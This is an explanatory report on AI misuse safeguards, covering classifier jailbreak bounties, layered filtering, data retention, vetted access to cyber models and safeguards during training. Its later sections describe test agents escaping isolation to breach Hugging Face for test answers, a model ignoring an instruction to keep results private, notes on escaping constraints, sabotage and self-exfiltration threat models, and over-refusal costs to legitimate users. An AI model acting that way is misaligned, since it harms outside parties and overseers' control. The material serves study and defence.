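The study tested two systems, and its best-known figures don't all come from the same one. The prototype guarded against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten test questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. At the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful participant got six across all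 their reports.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 of types held out of the training data. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. The system refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing power. The study therefore showed that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of human effort and that a usable filter can withstand automated attacks, but it didn't show that the usable filter would withstand human attackers.

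The testers' partial successes may matter less than they seem. Sharma and colleagues suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process. If a weapon required detailed answers for ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that success at each step is independent of the others and that the attacker can't fill a gap from a textbook, and neither assumption seems safe for a determined group.

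One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful classifier then checks the flagged conversations, and keeps the flag on 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

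| | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 9.5 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Still flagged after the second | 9.0 | 100 | About 1 in 12 |

The first classifier flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations, yet more than 99.9% of the conversations it flags are harmless. At 15 minutes per conversation, a person would need about 2,500 hours to read everything the first classifier flags and about 27 hours for the second.

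Running the careful classifier on all 10 million conversations would cost too much. If the cheap classifier costs 1 unit per conversation and the careful one costs 100, running the careful one on everything costs a billion units. Running the cheap one on everything and the careful one on only the 10,010 flagged conversations costs about 11 million, or 1.1% as much. The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, who are slower and even more expensive, so developers commonly use cheap screening before costly review.

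A developer also has to match its response to how sure it is that someone is misusing the model. Banning a customer requires stronger evidence than refusing a request, because wrongly closing an account does much more harm than wrongly cutting off an answer, particularly if the customer runs a business on the model.

### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

Anthropic's later systems use this kind of screening. Because testers had been getting past the older system with answers that looked innocent on their own, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This increased compute use by 50%, so they added a smaller classifier that screened traffic first and passed only about 10% of it to the exchange classifier.

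In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model already produces that activity when it writes an answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

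Testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
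|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing power. If the older system used about as much as the one in the 2025 study, the final version adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but they put the older system at 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design. They measured the 0.05% on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, without blocking anyone.

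The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system before it, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate, which is less likely to be luck. But the systems didn't all guard the same model, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards along the way.

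A bounty program can also miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Nobody in the program found one for the version with a small classifier in front, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising a request can make the model's answer worse, which helps the defender. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two kinds of disguise. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap is worrying because attackers can keep looking for a disguise that degrades the answers less.

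### Why layers do not simply multiply

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%) if their failures were independent. If 5% of dangerous requests use a disguise that defeats all three, and each safeguard still misses 10% overall, then each misses only about 5.3% of the remaining requests. About 5% of all dangerous requests would then get through, fifty times the first estimate, and nearly all of them would use the disguise.

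An attacker can make this worse, because the 5% is an average over everyone's requests and a person who finds the disguise will use it every time. Published success rates are also averages. In a sample of the 2025 testers' attempts, about 14% got past a model with only its refusal training, 2% got past it with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Those figures cover many people's mostly unsuccessful attempts, so they don't measure the chance of stopping someone who already has a method that works.

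The layers are likely to share weaknesses because they often have a common origin. If the constitution omits a dangerous technique, the synthetic examples will probably omit it too, and every classifier trained on them may miss it. A later review may also miss it if the software that picks conversations for review was trained on the same examples. In that case, no reviewer reads the conversation, and the developer doesn't learn about the gap.

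Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that different kinds of safeguard fail on different requests. They compared how their classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak tests. The rankings from the probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than those from two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced the success rate of attacks much more than combining two classifiers did. A developer adding a safeguard may therefore gain more from a mediocre one of a different kind than from another good one of the same kind.

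When a more careful classifier examines only what a low-compute one has flagged, an attacker has to fool only the low-compute one. This arrangement therefore doesn't add a layer in the way that two independent filters do, where an attacker has to fool both. In the invented example, the second stage removed 9,900 false alarms but also reduced correct detections from 9.5 to 9.0. Anthropic limits this loss by setting its probe to flag traffic liberally. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, over a hundred times the share that the system refused.

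### The cost to legitimate biology and security work

A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a small group of users. As a hypothetical example, if one request in 1,000 came from a biologist and the filter blocked 20% of those requests, this would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues did find a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

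When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and expected harmless requests to trigger them. When that happened, a less capable model answered instead. This affected people who asked about symptoms or laboratory results, among others. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on August 7 cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic did this without removing the whole filter, which suggests that many of the earlier switches had inconvenienced patients and students without adding much protection.

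Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, states that questions about research and development in the life sciences still go to its less capable Opus models. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, partly because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. The filters still redirect penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and requests to write code that exploits a flaw. Defenders need these skills as much as attackers do, so a filter can't tell them apart from the request alone. Anthropic exempts some vetted professionals from the restrictions.

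The same announcement gives a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, the version with lighter safeguards scored 60.9% and the public version 55.8%. Anthropic says its safeguards probably lowered the public version's scores. Some of the gap could be chance, and a benchmark with many security tasks would exaggerate the effect on ordinary programmers.

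Customers can also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). If they move to a product with weaker filters, the developer with stricter filters loses business and its filters no longer protect anyone from those users.

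### Reviewing conversations without keeping them

Many businesses use AI models under "zero data retention", a promise that the provider won't store their requests or the answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that make it difficult to let a provider keep this data. The provider can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, but it can't review the requests or answers later.

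In June 2026 Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period starting June 9, including for businesses that had been promised zero retention. Individual users saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic argued that some attackers try hundreds of versions of a request until one works, and that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. To limit the intrusion, it lets only a small group of approved staff read stored conversations, for example after an automated flag, and logs every access in a record that those staff can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

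Anthropic has since described an attack of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the company's September threat report covered an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A filter that keeps no record of a request after scoring it could easily miss that the requests were connected.

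In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, and they didn't. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations while the customer keeps the data or holds the only keys to it. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the text, and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. Customers can choose to share more if they want to appeal. OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. In its documentation, OpenAI still reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

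Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 and released an early version in late November. The customer must still keep 30 days of requests and responses, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer, who decides how to respond, and Anthropic, which can't read the conversations behind the alert. The scans can also catch AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into a database.

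This removes most of the conflict for a bank that worries about a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The bank has good reason to investigate, and its staff may already have clearance to read the material. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to handle alerts.

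The system is weaker if the customer is the attacker. A front company for a hacking group would receive the alert about its own activity. Anthropic would know that an alarm had gone off, but in the invented example above, only about one alarm in 12 was real even after two rounds of screening. Without seeing the text, Anthropic would have to ban a customer that is probably innocent, leave one alone that may be dangerous, or rely on the customer's explanation. Restricting the system to eligible organizations helps if Anthropic vets them well. Attackers who spread their work over several customers' accounts may also be harder to spot, because each customer stores only its own part of the evidence.

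Anthropic also accepted a gap in its safeguards while it built the system. In August it had called data retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests. But from September 1 it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new safeguards were ready. Even the early version took almost 12 weeks. During that period, Anthropic relied on filters that it had said could not catch the most sophisticated attacks. It may have judged that these customers posed little risk, or that losing them to OpenAI would be worse.

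## Restricting who may use a dangerous capability

Since a filter can't distinguish a defender from an attacker by the request alone, developers also decide in advance who may use a dangerous capability. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers. It also lets the developer identify each user, which deters people who don't want to be identified to the police.

A small program for trusted users can carry as much risk as a product with millions of customers. In the earlier worked example, 100 groups a year attempted a biological attack, and each group with an unguarded model added 90 expected deaths. Filters reduce the deaths each group adds, while access restrictions reduce the number of groups that get an unfiltered model. Suppose the public version blocks 99% of misuse, but one of the 100 groups poses as a legitimate user and gets approval to use an unfiltered version. The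 other 99 groups add about 89 expected deaths between them, and the approved group adds 90, roughly doubling the total.

### From no release to published weights

| Who can use the capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff | GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 |
| A few partners that the developer picks | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 |
| Vetted professionals who develop attacks for testing | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
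| Vetted professionals who do defensive work | GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters |
| Nobody in the general public, though anyone can use the rest of the model | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra since September 2026 |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss models |

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to around 50 named partner organizations in a program called Project Glasswing, according to TechTarget's *For CISOs, dawn of OpenAI Daybreak brings good and bad news*. OpenAI had started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies*. A week after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a wider group, starting with a few hundred users and planning to expand to thousands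 of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals its Mythos rival designed for cybersecurity pros* describes how OpenAI presented this as the more "democratized" approach.

The two programs may differ less than these numbers suggest, because if each of 50 partners lets 100 employees use a model, 5,000 people have access. The partners can at least supervise their staff, whereas nobody supervises an independent researcher.

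When a developer releases a model to everyone but withholds one capability, the restriction works only as well as the developer blocks requests for that capability. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

### What OpenAI checks and what it then allows

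OpenAI's access program for security professionals is now called Daybreak, and since August 10, 2026 it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for people who find unknown flaws and build working attacks to test systems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company approves individuals and organizations that do authorized security work. It verifies their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, and requires legal attestations.

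Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Red offers models that OpenAI has also trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the difference with requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that decrypts Chrome's cookies on a Mac without triggering the usual permission prompts. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, and Sol refused even with Blue access. Admitting the wrong person to Red is therefore a more serious mistake than admitting them to Blue.

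Approved users still face some controls. OpenAI monitors their activity, and from September 1 it required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI had earlier warned it might restrict that model for customers with zero data retention. Security companies can build services on the cyber models, but UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that those companies' customers don't get direct access to the models.

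OpenAI's newest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, has an added check on whether its behavior matches what the user has permission to do. OpenAI also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and by default it accepts automated requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI can end any user's access immediately, but it can't take back an exploit the user has already received.

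### How vetting fails

Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's license. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz then pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had found a flaw years before and asked for bugs at least as bad. In two hours it found one that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it, and the Debian Project, which maintains the code, fixed it. A driver's license proves identity but is almost no evidence of intent, so a criminal with a valid license could perhaps have passed the same check and kept the flaw secret.

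Someone can get around even a careful check by stealing an approved user's account. If each account has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, a program with 5,000 accounts would average five thefts a year. Hardware keys might cut the chance for each account to one in 10,000, but the program would still have a 39% chance of at least one theft a year.

A genuine professional can also misuse the model, for example by selling exploits on the side. This is hard to catch through monitoring because requests that would look alarming from an ordinary customer are normal for someone whose job is to attack systems. Whether an attack is a paid job or a crime can depend on whose network it targets, so the developer has to know which systems the user may attack, and often it has only the user's word for that.

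A model sometimes attacks something outside the agreed targets even when the user does nothing wrong. According to International Business Times, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded test runs when it had no safety instructions, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. That is a large improvement, but 0.07% is still about seven runs in every 10,000, and an automated search for flaws can involve many runs.

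### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards. A small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. This let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities without giving everyone the most dangerous ones. But anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

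Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

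Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. In its tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government shut down Fable 5 over help that people could already get from other models. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

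The order also interrupted the work of Mythos 5's partners, although Amazon's report concerned the public version. Some US organizations could use Mythos 5 again after the government approved it on June 26, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners, including those abroad. Steptoe, a law firm, warned businesses that a model they depend on could become unavailable indefinitely and without notice. Anthropic didn't know enough about its users to exclude only some of them, so a developer that may have to restrict a model by nationality or employer needs to collect that information beforehand.

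### Astra's withheld functions and GPT-6 Cyber

When OpenAI released its new model, Astra, on September 3, it also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue customers later. By November it was extending Blue access to more organizations and individual researchers, according to Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište*.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, followed on November 5. According to CNA, OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and at first gave it only to selected Daybreak Red customers; the other approved Red customers were to get access over the following weeks. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers. Early users of GPT-6 Cyber included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

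OpenAI's researchers had already used the new model to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Each exploit lets someone who can already run programs on a computer take full control of it. The researchers also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Most of these figures come from OpenAI alone, but the Firefox results have some outside support because Mozilla classified the flaws as highly severe and has begun releasing fixes.

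### Giving defenders a head start

OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that criminals will adopt whatever tools they can get, so the best way to reduce the risk is to equip trusted defenders before attackers catch up. The argument is strongest for widely used software, where giving a few hundred skilled people access can make everyone safer. When Justicz reported the Ubuntu flaw, the fix protected every server whose owner installed it, including owners who would never qualify for Daybreak.

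It is weaker for software that only one organization uses. Mozilla's staff won't find the flaw in a hospital's own booking system, so the hospital needs access itself, or a security company that has it, and must also pay for the work. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits, a negligible sum for a large bank but perhaps not for a rural water utility. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. This is a sensible response to unequal access, provided the money also reaches organizations that have no security staff who know how to apply.

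Private companies also decide who counts as a defender. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the US Treasury's technology team was reportedly trying to get access to check its systems. Companies can change the terms later, too. Justicz believes OpenAI recently made Daybreak Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, and users like him can appeal only to OpenAI. Government control would not automatically be better, since the Fable 5 order cut off defenders along with everyone else. A fairer system would publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals to someone outside the company.

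Restricting access prevents some defensive work, though the amount is hard to measure. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models frequently refused many defenders' requests before Daybreak expanded. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, responders couldn't use frontier models to investigate the attack, according to a security specialist in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. An organization under attack can't wait for vetting, so these programs help most if defenders enroll before they need them.

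The restrictions can still be useful. If OpenAI had given everyone GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, attackers could have started looking for the same Linux flaws before most of the fixes existed. But this advantage is temporary, so the case for restriction weakens as other models catch up.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these controls. It can't recall the weights or stop users from training the refusals away, just as it couldn't with a stolen copy. Fernholz reports that security professionals resent facing restrictions while attackers can run open-weight models with their guardrails removed. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so someone could misuse it without any company noticing.

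Testing before such a release therefore has to show what the model could do if someone retrained it for harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming Challenge for New Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, using specialized biological data and, for cybersecurity, practice on hacking competitions. The retrained model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model below the High threshold, but slightly better on biology than other open-weight models.

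OpenAI's framework requires strict controls on access to the weights of High models, which is incompatible with letting anyone download them. In effect, the company can publish a model's weights only if the model stays below High even after malicious retraining. Google's framework is more permissive because it makes an exception for open releases with enough benefit.

OpenAI called its result a rough upper bound on the harm, but the bound applies only to the methods and data its researchers had in 2025. Someone may later find a better way to retrain the same weights or connect them to better tools. The developer therefore has to leave a large enough margin for such improvements before release.

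### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. If the competitor then publishes the new model, the original developer's restrictions don't apply to it. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups that want to distill its models.

Suppose someone trying to copy a model wants 100,000 worked solutions to security problems. With 100 accounts, they could collect them in 30 days by asking roughly 33 questions a day from each. A busy professional might ask that many, so a per-account limit would hardly help. The developer would have to notice that the 100 accounts were asking related questions, or that they shared a payment method or network.

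Access restrictions make distillation harder because a copier can't train a model on answers it never receives. If the public version of Astra reliably refuses to demonstrate advanced hacking, a model trained on its answers should learn little about advanced hacking from them. That model may still learn programming and careful reasoning, which are most of what a hacker needs. An approved GPT-6 Cyber account would be far more valuable to a copier, which is another reason to vet Red applicants strictly.

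### What four months can buy

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open-weight model could match Astra by early January 2027 and GPT-6 Cyber by early March. The gap could be longer or shorter for hacking than for other abilities. Restrictions may also be useful for less time if another company sells a similar model with weaker checks.

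Defenders have to use that time to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that ten days after the kernel's developers received reports on the most critical flaws, they had fixed 61, and patches for another 43 were waiting for inclusion. At that pace, fixing all 948 flaws would take about five months, or about three if the waiting patches count as finished. The pace could easily change, and people already knew about some of the flaws, but this one project would take about four months with everyone working quickly.

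A fix in the kernel's source code also doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs it. Most organizations still test and deploy patches largely by hand, an analyst told TechTarget, and taking systems offline to do so disrupts their business. In the meantime, a published fix can show attackers exactly where the flaw was. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, did write in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and added that this "sounds lovely if true." ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him and also cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year.

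The search cost OpenAI about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 for each flaw it could exploit. If an open-weight model could soon do the same work at a similar price, a professional criminal working alone could afford to look for such a flaw. Fernholz compares the $1.2 million with the roughly $6 million OpenAI spent on computing for a famous problem in fluid dynamics. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI has other security programs, but the company says defenders have very little time. OpenAI could search more of the software that everyone depends on and pay maintainers to review the results.

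A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but people would need years to develop vaccines against many possible agents, improve the air in buildings and stockpile protective equipment. A four-month restriction on a model that helps people make biological weapons would delay the danger but leave defenders little time to prepare. Developers would have to restrict the model for far longer, which would work only if nobody published a comparable one.

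## Safeguards during training and internal use

When a developer holds a model back from the public, its own staff and systems usually keep using it. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, weeks before any customer could. Safeguards that filter customers' requests or check their identity don't apply at that stage.

### How a model can do harm before release

A model can take harmful actions during training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. Tasks for training agents involve running code and operating software over many steps. The model may learn to earn the reward by breaking a rule, which researchers call reward hacking. If its computer is connected to others, the model may break the rule on someone else's machine.

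Developers also use unreleased models internally. METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that these models, acting as agents, could sabotage AI research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Testing a model shortly before release is too late to prevent any of this. METR noted that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens must take strong precautions long before anyone uses their results, and argued that AI developers should do the same.

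Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could sabotage research by changing a few numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers toward dead ends. This could be hard to notice because researchers don't know the right answer in advance, so a sabotaged experiment can look like an ordinary disappointing one. Even without a sinister goal, a model that is trying too hard to finish a task might reduce oversight that gets in its way. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

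People inside the company are also a risk. Researchers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's refusals. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with access to an employee's account, could use these versions to get help that customers would be refused.

### Which rules apply before release

Early scaling policies mostly required misuse safeguards only for public deployment. This made sense for the threat they were meant to address, since outsiders can't use a model to build a weapon without access to it. But a model that acts on its own can cause harm without any outside user.

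| Threshold | When deployment safeguards must be in place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Before release |
| OpenAI's Critical | During development too, whatever the release plans |
| Google's critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Before external release only |
| Google's levels for AI research and misalignment | Before external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development |

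When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it said its safeguards had to cover both malicious use by people and unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI applies the safeguards against unauthorized actions to internal development as well as release.

Google's rules on misalignment begin at a lower level of capability than its rules on AI research. They apply once a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control." Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

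Both policies still leave gaps. Google exempts further development from these requirements, so they wouldn't cover a model that attacked an outside system during a training run. Google says it applies safety measures throughout training, but further training, unlike release, isn't conditional on them. It runs other checks along the way, but has to complete its full assessment of a new model only before the first external release. OpenAI's rule covers training but applies only once a model reaches Critical, so it didn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face incident and which OpenAI had rated High.

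### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. They reached a database that contained answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without the usual safeguards. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

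A day before announcing its models' role, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Transformer, OpenAI withdrew the model, recorded its misbehavior, improved the safeguards and then let staff use it again. OpenAI did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident.

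At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests going back to April. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta had revealed a similar incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general claimed the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it isn't clear how serious most of the 80 incidents were.

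Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face breach to a plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. The victims hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't have known about the test.

Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had suitable protection but wasn't using it in the test. It had a good reason, because testers need to know what a model can do if someone gets past its safeguards. But once they turn off the refusals and filters, they depend almost entirely on the isolation around the test. A policy that requires safeguards only at release therefore offers little protection while testers are encouraging an unrestricted model to carry out attacks.

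### Isolation without live internet access

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code and then decided case by case what could resume. By August 18, OpenAI had set stricter requirements:

- Code that a model writes has to run in a stronger sandbox, and so does any software that the model's output could compromise.
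- Network controls should ensure that breaking into one job or service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent access rights, and is investing in having its own models attack these barriers continuously.

The strictest version applied to Astra and all cybersecurity work. Much of that work stayed paused until staff moved it to the new environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

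This was not enough. OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard reports that the agents OpenAI assigned to attack its systems found vulnerabilities in almost all of these connections. On September 20, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without any internet access.

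Agents still need to practice using the web, so OpenAI built what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world" of stored web material. The agents keep their browsers and coding tools but can't access live sites. Anthropic had begun limiting its newer models' internet access about two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

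Disconnecting a model is difficult. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of hearing that the company should just unplug its models. Thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Adler had warned that separating whole data centers from the internet would in effect require research teams to work on site. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI's change seems less drastic because it disconnects the models' environments, and researchers can presumably still work from their offices.

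Isolating a model also delays some of the evidence a developer needs. A stored copy of a website can't react as a live one does, so a model may behave well when using copies but differently once its actions have real effects. Staff would first discover this when the model had live access, probably during internal use, when it can also reach company data.

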